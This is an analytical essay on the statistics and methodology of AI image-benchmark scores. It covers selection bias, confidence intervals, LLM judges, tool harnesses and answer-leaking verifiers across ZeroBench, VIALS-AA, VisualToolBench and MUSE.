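Suppose 46 models are exactly as good as the erratic model. Each has 20 questions that it solves half the time, so its score in a single run is the number of heads in 20 coin tosses. The expected score for each model is 10%, but the highest score among the 46 is 14.9% on average. Someone who reads the top score as the state of the art will overstate it by almost half.

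Real models differ in ability, so fewer of them compete for first place. If only five equally good models have a realistic chance, the best score is 12.6% on average, which is still too high. Pass@5 can have the same problem. A model that has a one-in-ten chance of solving each of 40 questions averages a pass@5 of 16%, with a standard error of 3.1 points between runs.

A fresh run of the leader corrects this bias, because the luck that put the model on top doesn't carry over. In this example, its new score will be 10% on average. The evaluator should report the new score alone, because averaging it with the old one would keep half of the bias. Rerunning the models just behind the leader also helps, since one of them may really be the best.

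Rerunning the same questions removes only the chance variation between attempts. If the leading model happens to be good at the kinds of image in the test, it will score well again, and only new questions can reveal that advantage.

ZeroBench's 7% and 19% are each the best score from a group of models, so both are probably somewhat too high. Some of this bias cancels out in the year-on-year difference, so the 12-point rise is likely to be less biased than the 19%.

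Comparing many pairs of models also produces false positives. With 46 models there are 1,035 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about 52 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026) provides software that corrects for the number of comparisons, and notes that one model's scores can vary more between runs than the published gap between two models. Simple corrections, such as dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, are too strict when all the models answer the same questions. For tests with at least 30 questions, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which accounts for the correlation between comparisons.

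### How Meta estimates its intervals

Large developers now publish intervals too, but they don't all use the methods that work best on small tests. In an appendix, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) refers readers to the method in an earlier document, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. That method is a bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results themselves:

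1. Draw as many questions as the test has, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each of these questions, draw from its recorded attempts in the same way.
3. Average the attempts for each question, then average over the questions.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the 95% interval from the spread of the results.

The method accounts for the choice of questions as well as the randomness of the attempts, so it applies to generalized accuracy. But it counts some of the randomness twice, because a question's average already reflects chance variation in its attempts, and drawing from those attempts again adds more. For the erratic model with five attempts per question, the standard error would be about 2.4 points instead of 2.2.

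For pass@k, Meta skips the second step and resamples only the questions. If a model solves a question once in five attempts, the question counts as a success under pass@5. Drawing five attempts from these with replacement would miss the one success 33% of the time, which would make the estimated score too low. The intervals Meta gets by resampling only the questions still reflect chance in the attempts, because that chance affects each question's result, although Meta says they capture only the variation between questions.

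Small tests are a bigger concern. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow with fewer than 100 questions and strongly advises against them. Those simulations used one run per question, so they don't directly test Meta's version, whose double counting widens the intervals. But resampling can't help when a model fails every attempt at 100 questions. Every new sample also contains only failures, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%. All 20 release models would have had this zero-width bootstrap interval for their pass@1 on ZeroBench.

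## Scores published by developers and by independent evaluators

In April 2026, the best published ZeroBench score roughly doubled, from 19% to 41%. The ZeroBench team had recorded the earlier score, on pass@5. The later one came from a benchmark table Meta published when it launched its model Muse Spark. The news site NewsX reported that the table listed 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 33% for Muse Spark and 29% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These were new models, but Meta had also tested them differently from the ZeroBench team.

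### Developers' scores since April 2026

In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), gives ZeroBench scores for K3 and four rivals, each with and without Python. The model card of the same name, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, repeats all ten scores. The table shows pass@5 in percent:

| Model | Published by | Without tools | With Python |
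|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Meta, April 2026 | – | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | Meta, April 2026 | – | 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, April 2026 | – | 29 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, July 2026 | 23 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Moonshot AI, July 2026 | 23 | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | Moonshot AI, July 2026 | 22 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Moonshot AI, July 2026 | 17 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Moonshot AI, July 2026 | 17 | 34 |

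Meta's April scores almost certainly come from runs with tools. *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* explains how models use Python in multimodal tests, though its ZeroBench entry doesn't mention Python again. GPT-5.4's score of 41% also matches what the slightly newer GPT-5.5 scored with Python in Moonshot's tests. Without Python, GPT-5.5 scored only 22%.

Most of April's jump probably came from Python and the rest of Meta's set-up, and only a small part from better models. Moonshot tested newer models than Meta did, but without tools they scored between 17% and 23%, close to the ZeroBench team's 19%.

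Scores with and without tools make more sense as two separate series. Without tools, the best score rose from 7% at release to 19% a year later and 23% in July 2026. With Python, it rose from 41% in April to 46% in July. A chart that joined the 19% to the 41% would make the switch to Python look like a year or more of progress in a couple of months.

The newest and least certain score is the 50% reportedly achieved by Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta released on October 15, 2026. The text of Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), contains no ZeroBench score and refers readers to a separate methodology report. The 50% belongs in the Python series only if the model had access to Python, and it is comparable with the April scores only if Meta graded both the same way.

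Even then, the evidence of progress would be modest. On 100 questions, scores in this range have to differ by nine or ten points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The rise from GPT-5.4's 41% to 50% is borderline. GPT-5.4's eight-point lead over Muse Spark and the six-point drop from GPT-5.5 to the newer GPT-5.6 Sol are both below that threshold.

Claude Fable 5's score of 46% may include some answers from Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot labels the model "with fallback", and in at least some of Moonshot's tests, Opus 4.8 receives the requests that Fable 5 refuses under its usage policy. Questions about menus and dumbbells should rarely trigger a refusal.

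Developers also choose which scores to publish. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4, it reported results on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images from many academic subjects, but none on ZeroBench. Meta's July report on Muse Spark 1.1 listed two image tests, neither of them ZeroBench. The omissions may have ordinary reasons, such as limited space. But if developers tend to publish the good scores, a series built from their announcements will rise faster than one from a team that tests every model.

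### Meta's method and the original protocol

Meta kept the ZeroBench team's 100 main questions and its pass@5 measure. Most of the rest of the set-up is different.

Python probably matters most. When a model writes code, Meta runs it in an isolated environment and returns the output, which can be text or images. A model working on the menu question can crop and enlarge one column at a time, read the prices and add them up in Python. In Moonshot's table, Python raised every model's score by 17 to 23 points.

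Meta blocks internet access while the code runs, so a model can't use the code to look up the question. But the models don't all run Python in the same environment. GPT-5.4 uses OpenAI's Code Interpreter and Gemini uses Google's Code Execution. If one of these has better image software or a longer time limit, the model that uses it will have an advantage.

Resizing images can lower scores because it makes small print harder to read. Meta shrinks large images to fit each provider's limits, which depend on the settings. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's "original" setting allows up to 10.24 million pixels and 6,000 pixels per side, while its "high" setting allows up to 2.56 million pixels and 2,048 per side. A photograph of 4,000 by 2,000 pixels would stay at full size under "original", but "high" would cut its width and height almost in half, shrinking digits 20 pixels tall to about 10.

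On OSWorld-Verified, a test in which a model operates a computer by looking at screenshots, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 64.7% to 74.0% when OpenAI preserved the original image resolution. Meta doesn't say which resolution setting it used for GPT-5.4, or whether Python received the full-size images, which would let the model recover lost detail by cropping.

Meta also ran every model at its highest reasoning effort, which probably raises scores. The ZeroBench team found no clear advantage for reasoning models at release, but those models couldn't use the extra reasoning to look again at a cropped part of the image. The highest setting is "high" for Gemini, "xhigh" for GPT and "max" for Claude, and these may not allow the same amount of reasoning.

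For each rival model, Meta reports the higher of the developer's published score and the score from Meta's own rerun. This can only raise the rivals' scores. If both results come from the same set-up and each has a standard error of 3 points, the higher one will be 1.7 points above the true score on average. That is a reasonable disadvantage for a company to accept when comparing its own product with others. It probably didn't affect GPT-5.4's 41%, since OpenAI had announced the model without a ZeroBench score and Meta had only its own run to report.

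Moonshot AI also departs from the original protocol, though less. It says that its ZeroBench runs follow the official setting, but it used a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7 for all of K3's results, which can raise pass@5. The launch post and the model card also give different top-p values for no-tool runs: one lists 1.0 and the other 0.95. The difference is probably small, but an outside team repeating the run would have to guess which value is right.

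### Exact match and LLM judges

Meta replaced the ZeroBench team's exact matching with an LLM judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The judge can accept correct answers in the wrong format, so this change should raise most scores, with the largest gains for models that often misformat their answers.

But a judge can also accept wrong answers. It might be lenient with "about 1,240" when the correct total is 1,238, or with a response that mentions two totals and doesn't clearly choose one. Pass@5 makes such mistakes more costly, because each question gives the judge five chances to make one. If a judge accepts a share e of wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent, a question with five wrong answers counts as solved with probability

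1 − (1 − e)^5

With e = 1%, this is 4.9%, so a model that really solves 30 of the 100 questions would gain 3.4 points on average from the other 70.

Rejecting right answers affects pass@5 much less than accepting wrong ones. If the judge also rejects 1% of right answers, the model loses credit for a question with one right answer in five only 1% of the time, and almost never for a question with several. This lowers its score by at most 0.3 points, so a judge that is equally likely to make either mistake still inflates pass@5. It deflates pass^5, because rejecting one of five right answers is enough to fail the question. If a model repeats the same wrong answer five times, the judge's mistakes won't be independent, and the inflation will be smaller.

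Real judge models are wrong more than 1% of the time on some tasks. Scale, a company that produces training data and runs public leaderboards, compared grades from OpenAI's o4-mini with those from human graders on one of its own tests. Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* reports about 88% agreement, with over 90% on objective criteria and about 78% on subjective ones. Comparing a number with a reference number is much easier, so I expect far fewer mistakes on ZeroBench, although the calculation shows that even a few matter.

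Meta's way of grading MedXpertQA, a multiple-choice medical test, is a compromise that would suit ZeroBench. Meta uses gpt-oss-120b only to find the letter that the model chose. On ZeroBench, a language model could likewise extract the final answer, and a simple program could compare it with the reference. Correct answers would then count even if they were badly formatted, but near misses would not.

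Changes in grading can affect published scores. Meta says in its July report that two models' results on a web-research test had changed slightly since the previous report because of fixes to its grading and infrastructure.

### How public tables go wrong

Many people see these scores on websites that collect them from developers' announcements. BenchLM, one of these sites, listed Kimi K3 at 23% on ZeroBench, its score without tools, and Muse Spark at 33%, its score with Python. K3 scored 41% with Python, so it leads Muse Spark by eight points when both use Python, rather than trailing by 10 as the listed scores suggest.

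That comparison is much better, but still rough. Two companies ran the tests three months apart, each with its own software, and an eight-point gap could be due to chance. The only firm conclusion is that Muse Spark's 10-point lead in the table came from the set-up.

Leaving models out can mislead readers just as much. The *ZeroBench* page on LLM Stats, another such site, ranked Muse Spark first among six models but omitted GPT-5.4, which scored eight points higher in Meta's own table. The site may collect only scores that developers report for their own models, and OpenAI hadn't reported one. The same page listed Muse Spark's score as 0.330 in one place and 0.3% in another; the second figure is too low by a factor of 100.

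On October 21, 2026, AnotherWrapper's *Zerobench Main Pass At 5* (2026) ranked Kimi K3 first with 23%, but K3 was the only one of the site's 395 models with a score. Comparing that 23% with the ZeroBench team's 19% gives a roughly correct picture of progress without tools, but it leaves out the several models that had scored over 40% with Python.

To prevent these mistakes, a table needs to list each score with its evaluator, date, tools, number of attempts and grading method. When a developer publishes scores both with and without tools, the table needs to include both.

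### VIALS-AA

Independent evaluators avoid some of these problems by running every model themselves. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, published results from *VIALS-AA* (2026) on November 6, 2026. *VIALS-AA* tests models on scientific images and is the company's version of Handshake AI's VIALS benchmark. Each model attempts 161 tasks three times in Stirrup, an open-source harness that lets it run code and inspect images. A task counts only if all three answers are right, a metric called pass^3.

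One task shows a small image (412 by 409 pixels) of a gel, a sheet on which a laboratory has separated proteins by weight. The model has to find spot 22 and read its approximate weight from the scale at the side. The correct answer is 40–50 kilodaltons.

GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image four times, looked at it and answered correctly after six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also answered correctly, after 18 turns. It measured the positions of the reference bands in pixels and calculated that the spot lay at about 48.7 kilodaltons. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times, then answered 50–70. It seems to have measured the printed label "22" rather than the faint spot beside it. By Claude's calculation, the label is at about 53 kilodaltons.

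All three models had the same tools, but sharing a harness didn't equalize their effort or cost. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% on the whole test and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. The cost per task ranged from $0.02 for GPT-6 Luna to $1.77 for Grok 4.7. At those prices, repeated independent testing is affordable, at least for a benchmark of this size. Three runs of all 161 tasks would cost about $10 for the cheapest model and $850 for the most expensive, not counting the cost of the judge.

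Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 103 of 161 tasks (64%), ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 101 (63%). The 95% interval extends about seven points on either side of such scores, so the differences between these two models and GPT-6.1 Sol, at 59%, are too small to rank them reliably.

Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra differ greatly in consistency. They would score about the same under pass@3, since each solves about three quarters of the tasks at least once in three attempts. But K3.1 Pro solves only 45% on all three, so it is right in some runs and wrong in others on about 30% of the tasks, compared with about 12% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis chose pass^3, which counts only tasks solved on all three attempts, because scientists can't rely on a result that changes between runs. Developers nearly always report ZeroBench scores as pass@5, which hides this kind of difference.

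Even independent evaluators often depend on developers for access to models. When Muse Spark came out, Meta offered its programming interface only to selected users, in a private preview (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Artificial Analysis discloses in *Muse Spark* (2026) that Meta gave it early access to benchmark the model. Artificial Analysis still controlled the questions, the harness and the grading, but a developer can decide who gets to test a model first.

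### VisualToolBench

Scale Labs gives every model on VisualToolBench the same six tools. The most important runs Python code on an image and returns the result to the model. The others include web search and a calculator. A model can make at most 20 tool calls per task, while the human experts who wrote the tasks typically need fewer than five.

The test has 1,204 tasks with 2,893 images, on subjects such as medicine, finance and sports. About half are single questions and the rest are conversations with several turns. The answers are longer than ZeroBench's, so o4-mini grades them against a list of criteria. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion that Scale marked as critical.

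The leaderboard can be used to track progress because the tools, the call limit and the judge stay the same. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 13.7%. GPT-5 with thinking, from August 2025, scored 18.7%, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 29.2%. A rise of more than 15 points on 1,204 tasks is far too large to be chance, but some of it may come from how Scale chose the tasks. Scale kept a task only if at least two of three leading models failed it, which gives later models an advantage, as on ZeroBench.

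Muse Spark 1.1 leads the table with 44.8%, more than 15 points ahead of GPT-5.4. Meta, the model's developer, had mostly published its own image scores. This score comes from an outside company, Scale, but Scale is not fully independent of Meta. *Life After Llama*, a news article about Muse Spark, reports that in June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its cofounder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. I know of no sign that Scale favored the model, but a lead this large would be more convincing from an evaluator without a financial link to Meta. Some of the lead may also be due to Muse Spark 1.1's later release, since it dates from July 2026 and its rivals on the leaderboard from March or earlier.

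On the leaderboard, Scale gives Muse Spark 1.1 an error margin of ±2.82 points, almost exactly what the usual formula produces for a score of 44.8% on 1,204 tasks. It gives GPT-5.4 a margin of ±0.13 and GPT-5 a margin of ±0.06, but the same formula would give both more than two points. The smaller margins probably cover only the variation between repeated runs, not the choice of tasks. With the wider margins, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro (29.0%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (27.5%) are too close to rank.

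### The same harness for all or the best for each

Artificial Analysis and Scale test all models with the same harness, while Meta often tries to find the set-up that suits each model best. Both are reasonable approaches to fair testing, but they can produce different rankings.

The main advantage of a common harness is that no model benefits from extra work by the evaluator. A developer has had months to learn which prompts and tools suit its own model, and perhaps a few days to try a rival's. If the harness is also public, as Stirrup is, outsiders can repeat the test and add new models to the series without deciding which prompts and tools suit each one.

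But testing every model in the same way can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. In ScreenSpot Pro, another image test, a model has to give the position of a button on a computer screen. Gemini normally gives the vertical coordinate first. A harness that reads the first coordinate as the horizontal one would mark most of Gemini's correct answers wrong, so Meta swapped the order for Gemini. Meta also suspected that Grok 4.2 was using a different scale from the one in the instructions, so it left out Grok's score until it could be sure.

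Kimi K3 has a similar weakness in tests with several steps. Moonshot AI warns that the quality of its output may become highly unstable if the harness doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning at each step. An evaluator who didn't know this could run K3 in the same harness as other models and get a score well below the performance its users see. Scale found that the effect of tools also depends on the model. Without them, GPT-5 did worse on VisualToolBench, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better.

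People who use a model for work usually choose tools that fit it, and an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should also test it with its best harness. For ScreenSpot Pro, Meta gave Muse Spark and Gemini a cropping tool and GPT a Python interpreter, aiming to give each model the tool that helped it most. When Meta evaluated Muse Spark 1.1, it ran rival models either with the same tools as its own model or with the tools built into the rivals' own services.

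It is hard to know when to stop looking for a better harness. Meta acknowledges that its set-up for agentic tests, where models carry out long tasks, may not get the best results from other companies' models. But choosing the highest score also favours results that were high by chance. If three harnesses are equally good for a model, and each run has a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the three scores will be 2.5 points too high on average. Choosing the harness on a separate set of questions avoids this bias.

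The best known result for a model can also change. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Moonshot reports each rival's best score across harnesses. Claude Fable 5 has 84.6% in Moonshot's launch post for K3 and 88.0% in the later model card. K3 has 88.3% in both, so its lead fell from 3.7 points to 0.3.

The choice of rule matters much more in some cases than in others. Kimi K3 scored 67.5% on DeepSWE, a programming test, in Moonshot's own harness and 67.3% in the simpler one that the official leaderboard uses. On Moonshot's internal programming test, K3 scored 73.7% in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and 72.9% in Moonshot's own. Both gaps are under one point, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex gained nine points from full-size screenshots and K3 gained 18 on ZeroBench from Python. In each comparison of K3's programming scores, both harnesses supplied what the model needed to write code.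 The large gains came when the evaluator provided something the model had lacked, such as a readable image or a way to enlarge it. A developer's score and an independent one should therefore be close when both set-ups give the model the same information and basic tools, so these are the first things to check when the gap is large.

A multi-year series of best-harness scores includes gains from better tools, which is right if the question is what people can get done with AI. To find out whether the models themselves have become better at reading images, evaluators need to hold the harness fixed, even if it gradually becomes outdated.

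### Models that evaluators can no longer run

Either rule is hard to apply once a model is no longer available. To let models use Python on ZeroBench and rebuild the record from February 2025, an evaluator would have to rerun every old model, because nobody can tell from a model's stored answers what it would have done with a crop tool.

It also isn't safe to estimate the missing scores from newer models. Using Python raised the scores of the five models Moonshot tested by 17 to 23 points, but an older model might have written faulty code or looked at the wrong part of the image. Adding 18 points to GPT-4o's 1% score from the release would mean guessing how well it used tools.

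GPT-4o may still be testable. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 but kept it available through the API, IntuitionLabs reported. OpenAI withdraws models from ChatGPT quickly, and it scheduled GPT-5.2 Thinking for removal three months after GPT-5.4 replaced it. But evaluators usually use the API, where models can last longer. Running GPT-4o with Python on ZeroBench would give the tool series a starting point from the benchmark's first year.

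Developers' own tables are little help in tracking yearly progress because they compare each new model with its current rivals. In April 2026, Meta compared Muse Spark with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. Of those four, only Gemini 3.1 Pro was still in the comparison for Muse Spark 1.1 three months later. For Muse Spark 1.3, the rivals were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, according to IntuitionLabs. Linking these tables into one series depends on the few models they share, and any change in how Meta tested those models will distort the link.

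Open-weight models make better reference points, because anyone who downloads the files can keep them and test them again. An evaluator could rerun one whenever the harness changes, to measure how much the change alone affects its score. Meta says Muse Spark Open can run on two desktop computers. Kimi K3 is harder to run, since Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised processors.

VisualToolBench uses o4-mini as its judge and Humanity's Last Exam uses o3-mini, and OpenAI could also withdraw these models. Meta departed from ZeroBench's original protocol by using gpt-oss-120b as the judge, but an evaluator can keep a copy of that judge and use it to grade a model from 2030 in the same way.

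## Experiments that keep the model and change the set-up

The most direct way to measure the effect of a set-up is to run the same model twice and change only the set-up. Moonshot AI tested Kimi K3 on ZeroBench with and without Python, and its score rose from 23% without Python to 41% with it. Both times, K3 made five attempts at each question at its highest reasoning effort.

Moonshot AI's model card gives a slightly higher top-p for agentic tasks than for image tests without tools, so the two conditions probably differed in that setting too. The higher top-p may have raised pass@5 a little in the Python runs, but it can't plausibly explain 18 points.

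### How much Python adds on different tests

The same card reports scores with and without Python on the image tests MMMU-Pro, MathVision and CharXiv. MathVision has competition mathematics problems with figures, and CharXiv has questions about charts from scientific papers.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MathVision | CharXiv | ZeroBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 81.6 → 83.4 | 94.3 → 97.8 | 84.8 → 91.3 | 23 → 41 |
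| Claude Fable 5 | 81.2 → 86.5 | 94.8 → 98.6 | 88.9 → 93.5 | 23 → 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.2 → 83.2 | 92.2 → 96.8 | 84.1 → 89.0 | 22 → 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 → 84.6 | 95.8 → 97.8 | 84.6 → 89.1 | 17 → 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 → 82.7 | 86.7 → 97.1 | 80.5 → 89.9 | 17 → 34 |

Every score rose with Python, but by no more than 10.4 points outside ZeroBench, partly because there was limited room to improve. K3 missed only 5.7% of MathVision without Python, so it could gain at most 5.7 points. Python removed 61% of those errors, compared with 43% on CharXiv, 23% on ZeroBench and 10% on MMMU-Pro. By this measure, Python helped K3 most on mathematics, where a model can often compute the answer in code. The comparison is rough because the ZeroBench scores are pass@5 and the others are averages of three runs.

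Access to Python can also change the gap between two models' scores. Claude Opus 4.8 trails K3 by 7.6 points on MathVision without Python and by only 0.7 with it. On ZeroBench, K3 and Claude Fable 5 tie without Python, and Fable 5 leads by five points with it, although a lead that small could be due to chance.

### Earlier models gained much less

Moonshot's technical report on an earlier model, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), has the same kind of comparison for the models of that time:

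| Model | ZeroBench without tools | ZeroBench with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 | 3 |

The average gain from tools was 1.8 points, and two of the five models did worse with them. On 100 questions, only Claude Opus 4.5's six-point gain is too large to be chance. The five models in the K3 comparison gained 19 points on average.

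The results table for K2.5 doesn't give the number of attempts. The ZeroBench team had recorded a best pass@5 of 19% by about early 2026, so the K2.5 scores are probably not pass@5 and don't belong in the same series as K3's 23% and 41%. The counting method also affects the size of a gain in points, but the relative gains differ greatly too. Tools raised the combined score of the earlier models by about a quarter and nearly doubled that of the later ones.

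The most likely explanation is that the later models are better at using tools, although Moonshot may also have improved its tools between the two reports. Either way, the small gains are another reason not to assume that Python would have helped GPT-4o as much as it helped K3.

Tools can raise a model's score without improving its use of images. On Humanity's Last Exam, access to tools raised K2.5's score from 21.3% to 39.8% on questions with images and from 31.5% to 51.8% on questions without them, a slightly larger gain in percentage points. On this test, the tools probably helped mostly by letting the model calculate or find facts.

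### MUSE, a harness that sends wrong answers back

A harness can do much more than run code for the model. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, built one that checks each answer and asks the model to try again if the check fails. The models are frozen, meaning that their internal weights don't change, so any gain comes from the harness. It works as follows:

1. The harness runs the perception tools that its designers have assigned to the type of task. For a word search, this is optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the characters in an image into text.
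2. It puts the question, the image and any tool output into a prompt and calls the model once.
3. A parser extracts the answer in a fixed form, such as a list of moves or the letter of an option.
4. A verifier accepts or rejects the answer. If it accepts, the harness stops.
5. If the verifier rejects the answer, the harness asks again. The new prompt lists the earlier answers, gives feedback on what was wrong with them, and includes a warning if the model has repeated itself. The model gets up to K of these repairs, with K = 3 in the main experiments.

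Lu and colleagues compared this with a single call to the same model, using the same parser and verifier but no repairs. They used four kinds of task. In grid planning, the model sees a small map and lists the moves that lead to a goal without touching a hazard. The geometry problems are multiple-choice. In the jigsaw task, the model chooses which of two patches fills the missing corner of a picture. In the word search, it has to count or locate a character in a dense grid of similar ones. The scores are percentages, first for the single call and then for MUSE:

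| Model | Grid planning | Geometry | Jigsaw | Word search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 → 61 | 51 → 88 | 75 → 81 | 3 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 → 59 | 61 → 98 | 79 → 96 | 30 → 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 → 65 | 72 → 91 | 62 → 99 | 5 → 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75 → 92 | 81 → 99 | 73 → 97 | 23 → 59 |

The grid scores are averages over maps of four sizes. On the 5-by-5 maps alone, GPT-5.4 rose from 34% to 65%.

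GPT-4o with MUSE beats GPT-5.4 without it on three of the four tasks, even though GPT-5.4 came out almost two years later. An evaluator who used MUSE for GPT-4o and a single call for GPT-5.4 would have concluded that OpenAI's models were getting worse at planning and geometry.

### What the verifier gives away

These gains overstate what the models could do all along, because the verifier often uses information that a person taking the test wouldn't have.

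In the geometry task, it compares the model's choice with the reference answer. Each question has four options, and the model can answer up to four times. A model with no ability in geometry would score 100% by choosing a different option each time. Choosing at random each time, with repeats allowed, would score 68%, compared with 25% for a single guess.

In one example, the question asks for the area of a shape inside a rectangle, and GPT-4o first chose the wrong option. In its repaired answer, GPT-4o calculates the area as 65/2 (32.5) and then claims that this equals 845/24 (about 35.2), the correct option. MUSE counts the question as rescued, although GPT-4o had still not solved it.

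Other repairs fixed real faults in the set-up. On another geometry question, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the problem and chose the right option in its first response, but the parser couldn't read the badly formatted text. On the same question, GPT-5.4 correctly worked out a length of 5, noted that this was the third option, and then gave the letter of the second. A harness could catch both mistakes without the reference answer, by checking the format and comparing the letter with the model's own working, so gains of this kind are elicitation in the usual sense.

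The jigsaw verifier gives both fair and unfair help. It places each patch in the picture and measures how well the pixels match along the edges, which any model with Python could do from the images alone. But it also checks the reference answer where there is one, and with only two options, learning that one is wrong shows that the other is right. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 93 right answers out of 150 to 149. GPT-4o made much less use of the hint and got only nine of its 38 retried questions right, probably because it often repeated the answer that the verifier had just rejected.

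In grid planning, the verifier runs the model's moves in a simulator and reports errors, such as contact with a hazard. This feedback is normal for an agent that can retry a route. But the simulator uses the true map, while the model has only a picture of it, so each failed route gives the model new information about where the hazards are. The score after repairs therefore no longer measures how well the model first read the picture.

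Feedback also has limits on this task. Opus 4.7 failed 41 times in single calls on the 6-by-6 maps, and in 37 of those failures its route hit a hazard. MUSE corrected only 19 of the 37. Lu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to the model misjudging where the hazards are in the image, which a harness can't fully repair.

### Separating the tool from the repairs

The word-search results allow a rough estimate of how much the OCR tool and the verifier each contributed. Lu and colleagues report how many of the 100 questions needed at least one repair. On the rest, the verifier must have accepted the model's first answer, which the model produced with the OCR text already available. For GPT-4o, 88 questions needed a repair, so 12 first answers were right.

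| Model | Single call, no OCR | First answer with OCR | After up to three repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 43 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 22 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23 | 41 | 59 |

The same subtraction for geometry, which has no OCR step, gives almost exactly the single-call scores, as expected. So OCR accounts for roughly half of the gain on word search. This help is fair because the OCR software uses only the image, but the rest of the gain depends on a verifier that has the reference answer.

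Lu and colleagues also tested whether the extra calls alone could explain MUSE's gains. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 each geometry and word-search question five times and scored the most common answer. GPT-4o's geometry score fell from 101 to 98 out of 200, and GPT-5.4's from 121 to 116. On word search, GPT-4o rose from 3 to 5 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 fell from 30 to 28. They conclude that the gains come from MUSE's structure and not from the extra calls.

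That conclusion goes too far, because a vote uses no information about which answer is right. A better control would be pass@4, because MUSE also gives the model up to four chances and stops at the first correct one. If MUSE scored higher than pass@4, the difference would show what the feedback adds beyond the extra chances. Another useful control would be a verifier that has only the image and the question.

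The experiment on the number of repairs also needs careful interpretation. For Opus 4.7 on the 6-by-6 maps, raising K, the maximum number of repairs, from 2 to 3 increased the share of valid routes from 69% to 81%, but raising it to 5 gave 78%. This drop is probably chance, because with about 100 maps each score has a standard error of around four percentage points. Some of the 12-point rise may be chance too. Lu and colleagues suggest that the drop comes from over-correction after too many repairs, but the harness stops as soon as the verifier accepts a route, so a fourth or fifth repair can't spoil a route that already works.

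A fair version of MUSE for ZeroBench would need checks that work without the answer key. For the menu question, the harness could compare the number of prices the model listed with the number of items it counted, and add up the prices again in code. This would catch missed items and addition errors, but not a price the model misread.

### Reasoning effort

A change in reasoning effort is easy to miss because the prompt, tools and grading can all stay the same. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it compared the new model at "max" effort with Muse Spark 1.2 at "xhigh", the older model's highest setting. ITmedia's *初回正答率の向上で「対話の往復」削減 Meta「Muse Spark 1.3」の推論強化と活用ポイント* (2026), a Japanese news article, gives the results for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The share of tasks completed in full rose from 17.9% to 32.0%, and the score with partial credit rose from 47.6%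 to 66.9%.

The new model and the extra effort both contributed to these gains in unknown proportions. Meta could have separated them by also running the new model at "xhigh". According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the company offered the existing effort settings on the day of release but delayed "max" for more safety testing. Early users therefore couldn't run the model at the setting used for the published scores.

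Cost can indicate roughly how much a model reasoned when the amount isn't known. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 54 on the company's general index, three points more than Muse Spark 1.1, at a higher cost per task. Longer reasoning may explain some of the gain. But cost also depends on the price of the model's output and the number of tool calls, so it is only a rough measure of reasoning.

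The number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces, is a more direct measure of reasoning. Two models can use very different numbers of tokens to get similar results. On AIME 2025, a text-only mathematics competition, *Kimi K2.5* reports a score of 96.1% for K2.5 with an average of 25,000 tokens, and 95.0% for Gemini 3 Pro with 15,000.

Moonshot's researchers also found a training method that shortened an earlier model's answers by 25–30% with almost no loss in accuracy. But models trained under strict length limits often did no better when later allowed to reason for longer. A higher effort setting may therefore help one model a lot and another hardly at all, even if the setting has the same name in both.

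Some modes run several lines of reasoning at once. Muse Spark's "Contemplating mode" does this with multiple agents, and Meta reported that it scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam. Using parallel agents changes the set-up much more than moving from "xhigh" to "max" does. Unless a table names the mode, readers can't tell whether a score for "Muse Spark" came from a parallel run.

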